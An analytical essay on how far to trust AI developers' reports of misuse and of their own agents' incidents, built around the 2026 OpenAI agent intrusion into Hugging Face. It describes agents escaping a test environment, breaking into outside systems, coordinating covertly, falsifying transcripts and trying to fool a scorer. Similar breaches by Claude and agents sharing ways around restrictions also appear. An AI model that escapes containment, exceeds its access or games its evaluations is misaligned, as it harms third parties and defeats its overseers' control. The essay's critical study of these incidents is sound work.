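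OpenAI's own rules gave it another reason for caution. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The company promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The description of a model that would most impress an investor was therefore also the one most likely to oblige OpenAI to stop work on it. Some AI safety experts thought the July attack might show that OpenAI had already crossed the critical threshold, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. Newton thought so too, since OpenAI had said that its models found and used a zero-day. But one zero-day does not show that a model can exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems",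 so the attack alone did not settle the question. OpenAI did not answer Newton when he asked, and told Fortune that it was conducting a "thorough review".

Companies can also delay a report. *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) recounts that in September 2026, OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the previous few months in which its agents had accessed outside databases, including Australian and US government ones. Outsiders can't tell from the dates alone whether a company found an incident late or knew about it and waited.

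### How one report can be biased in two directions

In a misuse report, the developer appears mainly as a defender that caught someone else, while in an agent incident report it is the party at fault. The table gives the direction in which each kind of report is most likely to err, inferred from the incentives rather than measured.

| Subject | Misuse report | Agent incident report |
| --- | --- | --- |
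| What the model can do | Usually overstated, unless buyers would blame weak safeguards | Overstated for investors, understated if company rules would require a halt |
| How much people directed it | Understated, because an autonomous attack is bigger news | Understated, because it clears staff of intent |
| Damage to victims | Either way, since serious harm makes both the catch and the misuse look bigger | Understated |
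| The developer's own conduct | Fast detection overstated | Poor containment and slow detection understated |

Claims about autonomy are the hardest for readers to interpret because they can both help and hurt the developer. If OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any instruction, the model is impressive and no employee ordered a crime. Both conclusions suit OpenAI, but an attack nobody ordered also raises the question of why nobody was monitoring the agents. In a misuse report, saying that the model did a large share of the work autonomously also advertises the model, but the developer has to admit that its safeguards failed.

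Several critics accused OpenAI of playing up the model's abilities while playing down its own responsibility. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that understated how serious the matter was. The National reported that she objected to OpenAI presenting the affair as a "partnership" with Hugging Face, which in her view had simply caught someone exploiting its systems and found out it was OpenAI. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, wrote that if he had committed "felony computer hacking", lawyers, not his marketing team, would have written his press release. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, compared OpenAI to a chemical company that announces a spill by describing how potent the chemical is.

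OpenAI's description of the attack as "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" gives these critics some support, because the phrase would suit a product launch. But Hutchins's joke also gives a reason to doubt the marketing theory. A company that expected prosecution would probably have let its lawyers write the statement, so the tone may only show that OpenAI did not expect to be prosecuted.

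Higgins also objects to the word "rogue", which he thinks excuses OpenAI by suggesting that the agents broke rules. He argues that OpenAI had not restricted its agents from reaching outside servers in the incidents it disclosed in September. His evidence is a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned a review of how agents used the internet during training and evaluation. The post doesn't establish which restrictions were in place. Still, calling the agents "rogue" prejudges whether they broke rules. To judge that, readers need to see the agents' instructions and the limits on their access, and OpenAI holds both.

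### When is an admission credible?

People tend to believe a statement that harms the person who makes it, because few people would make one up. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this reasoning.

Suppose a developer could make 200 claims, 100 true and 100 false, so a reader starts out 50% confident in any one of them. The developer would publish 90 of the true claims. If it would also publish 30 of the false ones, 90 of the 120 published claims are true, so readers should be 75% confident in each. If it would instead publish 60 of the false ones, 90 of the 150 published claims are true, and readers' confidence should rise only to 60%.

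| Chance of publishing a true claim | Chance of publishing a false claim | Belief after publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |

In the last row, the developer is as likely to publish a false claim as a true one, so the report is worthless as evidence and the reader's confidence in the claim stays at 50%. An incentive to exaggerate can remove the support that a report gives to a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Confidence would fall below its starting point only if the developer were more likely to publish the claim when it was false. Critics who conclude that a story is untrue because OpenAI benefits from it haven't established that.

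Admissions work differently because companies are reluctant to make them. Suppose the developer would admit only 30 of 100 real incidents, and would invent a damaging admission in only one of 100 other cases. Readers would then see 31 admissions, 30 of them true, so a published admission would be about 97% likely to be true. But readers who trusted every admission would still badly undercount the incidents, because 70 would go unreported.

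The probabilities also differ between claims in the same report. Anthropic would have taken a large risk by inventing GTG-1002, because the authorities and companies it says it notified could have exposed it. It risked much less by choosing a flattering unit for Claude's share of the work, since nobody outside the company could recompute the figure. A reader can reasonably put the first kind of claim near the top of the table and the second nearer the bottom.

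An admission deserves this extra credit only if it hurts the developer overall. If a developer admits that its model escaped and investors respond by raising the company's valuation, the admission was not against the developer's interest. The underlying disagreement between Thickstun and Newton is whether such admissions hurt developers overall, and neither offers a way to measure that.

It also matters whether the developer had a choice. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Harvard computer scientist James Mickens praised OpenAI and Anthropic for reporting attacks by their own models, because they could easily have kept quiet. It is doubtful that OpenAI could have. Hugging Face had already published its account, noted that language models seemed to be involved, and contacted law enforcement. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the suspicion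 that OpenAI did nothing about the attack, and perhaps didn't know about it, until then. If OpenAI expected investigators to trace the attack, coming forward was less damaging than waiting. The admission is therefore little evidence of how candid OpenAI would be if no victim had noticed. It is still strong evidence that OpenAI's models were responsible, because a company has little reason to admit to an attack its models didn't carry out.

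The credit also covers only the damaging parts of a statement. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court applied a similar rule to confessions, holding that the hearsay exception for statements against interest does not extend to the parts that don't incriminate the speaker. OpenAI's statement that its models broke into Hugging Face is damaging, so it gets the credit. The company also wrote that the models were "hyper-focused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", the set of 869 hacking exercises they were working on. That part makes the attack sound like excessive diligence on a test, so it needs its own evidence. Mickens found both companies' accounts plausible, but said the public could not know whether the companies had left anything out.

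### What studies of reporting have found

Two studies compared what companies report publicly with a wider set of events, and both found that the reporting follows the companies' commercial interests. Neither study covers OpenAI's or Anthropic's reports.

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies warn investors about the kinds of AI harm that later occur. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event and could check whether each mentioned that type of risk.

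For 950 of the 1,901 incidents (50%), the company did not disclose that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident. For 845 (44.5%), it disclosed the risk both before and after, and for 99 (5.2%), only after. Companies reported only 33 of the actual incidents (1.7%) in their filings. Filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The researchers concluded that companies disclose the risks that might cost them money. Cyberattacks were among the better-covered types. Coverage has also improved overall, with the share of incidents whose type of risk was never disclosed falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

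The 1.7% figure counts only reports in SEC filings, so a company that described an incident on its blog but not in a filing would count as not reporting it. Companies didn't necessarily break the law in the other cases. One misleading image in a Google search, for example, is unlikely to be material to a company of Alphabet's size. The 50% coverage figure is generous to the companies, because a general warning about a type of risk was enough to count. The databases rely on press coverage, so they miss incidents that the press didn't report.

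The study excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a large gap, because the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The researchers also used two of Anthropic's Claude models to sort the incidents and filings. This is probably a minor weakness, because a human coder checked 100 incidents and agreed closely with the main model.

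Companies often describe a risk as hypothetical after it has happened, a pattern that seems especially relevant to agent incidents. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had materialised. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite research finding that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. If so, a company benefits from issuing broad warnings early and gains little by adding later that one of them came true.

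The second study concerns security companies, which published threat reports long before AI developers did. *A tale of two cybers* (2021), by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, examined 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial vendors and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as journalists, activists and charities, and 22 focused on them. Eight traced the use of commercial spyware against specific targets. The researchers argue that public reports are mainly marketing for paid services, and that charities can rarely afford those services.

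The 13% figure can't establish bias by itself, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hits civil society. Deibert also founded Citizen Lab, which produced many of the independent reports used for comparison, and the researchers accept that those reports are also biased. Their case study of APT28, a Russian military hacking group, is more convincing because it includes a comparison from within the industry. The security company SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in one APT28 phishing campaign belonged to civil society. Of 57 commercial reports on the group, only 15 mentioned such targets and two gave them priority. Someone who read only vendors' reports would have misjudged whom the group attacked, even if every report was accurate.

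Maschmeyer and colleagues expected vendors to favour cases with an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 has all three: a claimed first, targets that included large technology companies and government agencies, and a Chinese state-sponsored group. This doesn't make the account less likely to be true, but if developers choose cases the same way, readers will see a disproportionate number of dramatic operations and few of the routine ones that most victims face.

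### Security vendors, paid evaluators and the press

Outsiders who comment on developers' reports have interests too. In 2015, when Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade worked for the security company Kaspersky, he wrote that security vendors published threat reports for a "PR-coup" that would win customers and the industry's respect. In 2026, as an executive at another vendor, SentinelOne, he told Johnson that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". He may be right, and his earlier frankness counts in his favour. But a company that sells conventional defences does best if customers think that AI attacks are serious and that those defences can stop them.

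A vendor helped produce one of the least reliable numbers in this field. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four researchers worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity vendor. The paper urged organisations to adopt AI-powered defences as part of a broader strategy.

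The exact figure was 2,272 of 2,811 attacks, or 80.83%. The researchers' table shows that they reached 2,272 by labelling eight criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counting every attack by those groups. This method would count all of a group's attacks as AI-driven even if the group had used a chatbot only once, to improve an email.

The evidence for the labels was also poor. For four of the eight groups, the table cites advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, but Gooding (2025), in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware*, pointed out that none of these advisories mention AI. Those four groups carried out 1,707 of the attacks. Unless the researchers had better evidence for them, at most 565 attacks, or 20% of the total, can be counted as AI-powered, even if every attack by the other four groups is included. The researchers also gave the 2017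 malware WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks.

Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's report, called the findings "almost complete nonsense", and Hutchins wrote that he had laughed at the methodology. MIT Sloan then withdrew the paper and posted a note that it was "being updated", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Michael Siegel, one of the researchers, replied that the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing and that people should find a way to measure it. The paper's summary went much further and presented the 80% as a fact.

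The vendor's involvement doesn't prove that a wish for sales caused the error, since two academics also co-wrote the paper. Critics could challenge the 80% in detail because the researchers had published a count for each group and cited their sources. Anthropic published no such breakdown for its 80 to 90%, so nobody can check that figure in the same way.

Developers decide which outside evaluators may examine their models, and they pay some of them. For example, Irregular is a security company that tests models for AI developers, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, depends on developers for access. An evaluator may lose its next contract if it embarrasses a client, but it may also lose its reputation if it misses a serious problem, so its bias may not always favour the developer. Some of the security professionals Johnson interviewed complained that there was no truly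 independent review. Readers should at least know who paid an evaluator, who set the questions and whether the developer could edit the findings.

News organisations gain from alarm more directly. *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?* (Newport, 2026) collects some of the first coverage of the Hugging Face attack. The Wall Street Journal called it "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares", The Hill wrote that agents "went rogue", and the Associated Press mentioned *The Terminator*. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, received more emails about the incident than about any other recent AI story, which may explain why editors wanted it on the front page.

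Sceptical stories attract readers too. *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026), published by the technology site Futurism, accused OpenAI of "using scare tactics to manipulate public opinion". It relied partly on Thickstun's Guardian article, and Hindustan Times based its own story on an interview with him. A reader of all three might think that several experts had independently reached the same conclusion, but the GPT-2 argument in each came largely from Thickstun.

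The ransomware figure spread in a similar way. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, published on a security news site in September 2025, Sivesind (2025) wrote that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks. The paper that reported the figure had been public for five months by then, including the table on page 9 that undermined its headline.

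## What can victims and other outside parties confirm?

A developer's motives matter less when someone else has evidence of the same event. Hugging Face published its account of the attack on it before it knew who the attacker was, and OpenAI then described the same days from the attackers' side. The public learned of most other known agent incidents from the developer alone, or from traces that outsiders found on public websites.

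### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an attacker that got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters (groups of linked servers) over a weekend. From more than 17,000 recorded events, the company concluded that an "autonomous AI agent system" had driven the attack from start to finish. It did not know which model the attacker had used, and suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked past its safeguards or an open-weight model with none. Both guesses were wrong, because OpenAI was running its own models with reduced safeguards.

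OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. (The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this first contact to 16 July.) OpenAI's August technical report describes what happened next. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's internal systems. Staff traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test but did not yet connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside account. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

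This is strong evidence, because each company had collected its half before they compared their findings. Only OpenAI has published the details of the match, and it has not named the service that hosted the outside account. But Hugging Face could have contradicted OpenAI, and it instead published a timeline that identifies OpenAI's models as the attacker.

A victim can also have decisive evidence without recognising it. Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server, yet the company wrote on 16 July that it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI does not say when the name was found, so Hugging Face may have found it only after that date.

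The August report also shows that OpenAI's first statement could mislead readers. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the break-in at Hugging Face and added that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", so a reader could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack by itself. But the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own servers and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI had also let an earlier warning pass. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents in a test that were using an internal software store as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

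### Comparing the two accounts

Hugging Face published its forensic timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 28 July. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces long extracts from it. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

| Point | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the activity | 9 July, 02:28 UTC (first action recovered) | 8 July, 00:06 UTC (agents reach the internet) |
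| First commands on the server used as a base | 9 July, 04:01 UTC | 9 July, 08:30 UTC |
| Time inside Hugging Face | Roughly two and a half days | 11 to 13 July |
| Scale | About 17,600 actions | Code run on 41 dataset-processing workers; four private code repositories copied |
| Customer content reached | Five datasets of test solutions | Private dataset rows and archives, with no total |
| Human direction | Nobody directed the individual steps | OpenAI did not intend the attack |

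The dates in the two companies' accounts mostly agree. OpenAI's account starts earlier because it covers the agents' escape from the test environment, which Hugging Face could not see. OpenAI first records secrets leaving a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. These times are 2.4 days apart, in line with Hugging Face's own estimate.

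The clearest conflict concerns a server at Modal, a cloud company, where the agents took over a customer's program and used it as their base. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of the timeline, reports that the agent was running commands there with full administrator rights at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first commands to 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator rights to 11:34. Hugging Face's times are probably more accurate because it recovered its log from that server, but OpenAI may have dated the events from a different agent's run. The difference of a few hours is unimportant, but it is known only because both companies published their times.

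Hugging Face's figure of 17,600 actions covers everything the company recovered from 9 July onwards, including both preparations on the Modal server and actions inside Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. They averaged one every 22 seconds over four and a half days, a pace that a few people with scripts could match. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who had access to OpenAI's transcripts, later counted about 700 agents in the attack. That would be only 25 actions per agent, so Hugging Face's log probably contains a small part of what the agents did.

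While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the Modal server and matched them against records from its platform. Most victims never see the attacker's logs. The agents had administrator rights on that server, however, so they could have deleted entries. The match is good evidence that the retrieved entries are real, but it can't reveal everything that is missing.

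The two accounts are also not fully independent. OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it was contributing to Hugging Face's post-mortem, and Hugging Face's timeline cites OpenAI's statement for the escape from the test environment. The timeline's claim that no human directed the individual steps is probably also based at least partly on what OpenAI told Hugging Face. The disclosure of 16 July contains far less information, but it is better corroboration because Hugging Face wrote it before it knew that OpenAI was involved.

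### What Hugging Face's evidence settles

Hugging Face's records establish that the attack happened and are the best evidence of the damage. The company reported that the agents read some operational data about searches, and that the only customer content they reached was five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. It inferred the connection with the tests from the datasets' names and files, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

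On its own, the sentence about five datasets understates the damage because it leaves out the company's own data. OpenAI lists stolen source code and credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. It also describes several occasions when agents copied rows from private datasets, but readers can't tell whether all of those datasets are among the five. Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of the agents' encrypted material, so even its own inventory may be incomplete.

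The evidence on autonomy is more mixed. At the Slush conference in Helsinki in November, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf explained how the security team had recognised an unusual attacker. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the team saw many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, and that working in parallel like this did not look human. This is good evidence of automation, but a person could still have chosen Hugging Face as the target and then started the agents. The victim's logs would look much the same in that case, so only OpenAI's instructions to the agents can rule it out.

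Hugging Face can say more about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI said they were after solutions to the test they were taking. Hugging Face knows which files they targeted, and the recovered log includes answers they submitted to the test. Both fit OpenAI's explanation, and Hugging Face had little reason to invent a motive that makes the attack look less sinister.

Inferring the agents' attitude from their commands is riskier. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", because it had made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. The log can show that the agent used this mode, but not whether it did so to avoid harm, to avoid detection or just to test its permissions.

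The companies also describe the incident's novelty differently. OpenAI called it unprecedented and wrote that its models had used zero-days against Hugging Face. Hugging Face described the individual weaknesses as familiar and within a capable human's ability to find, and thought the real change was the volume of attempts. These statements are compatible, because a flaw can be unknown to the software's owner and still be of a common type. Hugging Face's description is more useful to other defenders, although it is less flattering to both companies.

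Hugging Face has its own reputation to protect, so its account needs checking too. It did admit that its systems raised alerts during the attack but underrated their seriousness, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Modal is a third, limited witness. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Modal confirmed its customer had left a program open to anyone on the internet, and said the agents had not compromised the platform itself. Modal's account supports the claim that the agents used the server, but Modal was also defending its own product.

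### How other incidents came to light

Anthropic found its cases after OpenAI's announcement, by reviewing records of 141,006 earlier test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three organisations. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* adds that this happened in six runs, or about one in 23,500, and that four of the six affected the same organisation. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

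All three incidents involved a test environment belonging to the evaluator Irregular. The models were supposed to attack practice targets, but a configuration error let them reach the internet. Irregular presumably has its own records and could check parts of Anthropic's account. It isn't neutral, though, because Anthropic is its client and the error occurred in its own environment.

In one of the three cases, other companies should also have evidence. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, where Claude obtained credentials that it used to enter the company's systems. PyPI removed the package, so it could confirm that the package existed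 and when it was available, but not that a model had written it.

Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes.

OpenAI took much longer to tell one of the victims in Australia. During training, an experimental model had to find how much public money the state of Victoria spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it could not find the figures, it broke into Medicare's statistics service on 18 June, ran commands and downloaded internal files and credentials. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that OpenAI apologised on 28 September and admitted that it should have shared its first findings with the authorities earlier.

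OpenAI says that the model did not reach patient records. The agency that runs the service would be best placed to confirm this, but that is harder after 84 days if it has deleted some of its logs. On 4 October, the list of affected institutions grew from four to five with the addition of the National Parks and Wildlife Service of New South Wales. A victim that relies on the developer to notify it may not know to investigate until the developer's review reaches its case.

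Outsiders played the largest part in the case of DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the web for unauthorised agent activity when they found more than 15,000 edits there, dating back to May, by agents sharing ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. Reuters published the findings on 4 September. According to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks without disclosing it.

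Anyone could read the edits, so the event was easier to check than any of the others, but it was harder to establish who was behind it. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, though a prankster could have chosen them. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. The agents also set up backup pages when moderators deleted their messages, which makes the link to OpenAI more plausible. The best evidence for the link is that OpenAI officials reportedly already knew of the activity.

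| Case | Who noticed | Who disclosed it | Delay | What outsiders could confirm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 5 and 10 days from the start of the break-in | The intrusion, its timing, much of the damage and the link to OpenAI |
| Three organisations breached by Claude | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | Anthropic | Up to four months | In one case, that a malicious package existed and ran |
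| Medicare statistics | Apparently OpenAI | OpenAI | 84 days to tell the government | Access to the service, if its logs survive |
| DseWiki | OpenAI and, separately, two researchers | The researchers, through Reuters | About three to four months | The edits and where the traffic came from |

An automated alert started the inquiry that led OpenAI to Hugging Face, though only after the attack was over. The Next Web therefore slightly overstated the case when it concluded that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had ever found a breakout through automated detection. OpenAI's monitoring may have improved since. It detected an agent's escape within minutes in a later episode on 20 September, according to a lawsuit that California filed against the company on 16 November. The training run still continued for another two hours before anyone stopped it.

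In the same lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had disclosed only 27 such incidents. If so, the public knows about at most a third of them. According to NPR, the total is also higher than the number outside researchers have found.

The figure of 80, however, comes from OpenAI, so it is not independent confirmation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes these as cases the company reported, "not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks". Some may never have affected anyone outside OpenAI. California says it could not get the details. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's legal complaint, which says OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen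 messages. OpenAI says that it has cooperated and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major lab has. No court has tested the allegations.

### What recovered software can prove

Sometimes outsiders recover the attacker's program instead of a log. Two cases from 2025 illustrate how much depends on where the copy came from.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported a program called LAMEHUG, which attackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. When someone opens it, the program uses an open-weight Chinese model hosted on Hugging Face to write commands, then runs them to collect information from the computer. CERT-UA attributed LAMEHUG with moderate confidence to the Russian group APT28. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had seen APT28 use the same program, which it calls PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine.

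LAMEHUG, like some other malware, contacts a model while it runs, so anyone with a copy can find the request in its code. The file doesn't contain the model's answers, which can differ from one computer to the next, and it doesn't prove that anyone used the malware. The evidence of an operation comes from the emails that CERT-UA traced to government offices and from Google's observations.

There was no such evidence for PromptLock, which the Slovak security company ESET announced in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET had found copies on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and could see that the program used one of OpenAI's open-weight models to write scripts for finding, copying and encrypting files. ESET said it had not seen PromptLock in a real attack and that the program looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work.

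About a week later, researchers at New York University identified PromptLock as their own prototype, which they had uploaded to VirusTotal during testing, and ESET updated its announcement. The company had described the code correctly and warned readers about its status, but "AI-powered ransomware" suggested a criminal operation to many people who did not read as far as the warning. ESET could not tell from the files whether a gang or a university had written them. For any such discovery, it therefore helps to know whether the copy came from a victim's computer or from a public collection.

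### What a repeated test can prove

Outsiders can also try to reproduce part of a reported event. JFrog, which makes the software store that OpenAI's agents broke through, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and test the fixes. JFrog's release notes credit eight flaws to OpenAI staff, as Simon Willison (2026) found in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a post that shares its title with Hugging Face's timeline. The notes are good evidence that the flaws were real and that an attacker could have used them, but they don't establish that agents did so in July. Because the notes credit people, a reader who didn't know about the attack would probably assume that OpenAI's staff had found the flaws in ordinary security work.

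Tests of a model's abilities have a similar limit. In its July statement, OpenAI cited an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran GPT-5.6 Sol and other models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. OpenAI took the results as evidence that such models can increasingly sustain long, complicated operations, and argued that the Hugging Face attack implied these abilities also work against real systems.

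The institute controls the model's instructions and the network in such a test, so it can establish what the model does under those conditions. Its results make OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face more believable, because a model that failed every exercise would be unlikely to have carried it out. But the results don't confirm that the attack happened, since they would be the same if it hadn't.

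The institute's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also did not cover the model that OpenAI says carried out most of the intrusion, an internal research model that it never planned to release and has since locked away. To repeat the attack faithfully, an outsider would need that model, hundreds of agents with a way to communicate, the reduced safeguards and the original flaws, some of which the companies have repaired. A failed attempt with a different model or a repaired system would therefore be weak evidence against OpenAI's account.

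## What can investigators establish when a developer lets them in?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to the transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. They learned far more about why the agents acted as they did than Hugging Face could from its logs. But OpenAI chose the dates they could study, agreed the questions in advance and could redact what they wrote.

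### Six days at OpenAI

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, and the investigators started work on the company's premises that evening. They planned to stay two days. OpenAI then invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. Over the three visits, they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to search the transcripts. It estimates that it used about $400,000 of credits, or roughly $67,000 a day. Because METR spent the credits on the investigation itself, they gave it little financial reason to favour OpenAI. But few outsiders could afford to repeat the work without a developer's help.

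The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym test contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the last question. A "yes" would shift some of the blame to the test's designers, as METR's answer partly does. The designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break in the way the instructions require, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. However, OpenAI itself had decided to launch tens of thousands of agents at once and to give some of them enough budget to run for days.

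### Why the number of transcripts mattered

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then roughly 200 more. It had selected all of these, about 285 in total, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. Investigators can use these transcripts to help reconstruct the attack, but not to determine what share of agents took part, because the search was least likely to find agents that didn't.

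To estimate how much activity was missing from their transcripts, the investigators took 100 random messages from the message board that the agents had set up. Fifteen concerned the attack, and only three of those came from agents whose transcripts the investigators had. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them, which suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

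| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Main kinds of activity clear, most transcripts missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Nearly complete for users of the main board |

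On 3 August, METR had offered OpenAI a choice between supplying broader data and letting the report come out sooner with a clear warning that the data was incomplete. OpenAI chose the warning, saying that the full data would take substantial extra time to collect. METR wrote in its next draft that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI confirmed this, collected a larger set and invited the investigators back. METR does not say that the draft changed OpenAI's mind. But a report with that warning would have done little for OpenAI's credibility, so the freedom to print it probably gave METR some leverage.

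For the last visit, OpenAI used a simple search to find every ExploitGym run that had touched the main message board between 7 and 13 July. METR repeated its test on the enlarged set, concluded that agents in it had written 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages, and put the true share at "well over 95%". If the true share were only 95%, a sample of 100 would contain at most one message from outside the set about 4% of the time, so 95% is a reasonable lower bound. The test can't detect agents that attacked Hugging Face without ever posting on this board.

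The investigators rewrote much of their report after the last visit. Until then, they could not follow messages from writer to reader across the whole board and did not know that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

### What the investigators added to the public account

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them, including the 700 or so that joined the attack, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Around 95% ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators used AI agents to search and classify the transcripts, so these counts are estimates.

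The transcripts also contain evidence about human direction, which Hugging Face's logs lacked. According to METR, each agent had instructions to break into its target program using one specified flaw, and a warning that other approaches would fail the test. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have started when an agent noticed a restricted dataset on 9 July and asked the others for help. Nothing METR reports suggests that a person chose Hugging Face as a target.

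Readers still can't see the exact wording of the instructions. OpenAI left its prompt out of its technical report and did not respond when asked about it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The biggest surprise was METR's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI had described its models as intent on finding a solution to the test, and many news reports took this to mean that the models were stealing answers. METR found that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. But they believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answer legitimately, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have passed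 by submitting the answers they already had.

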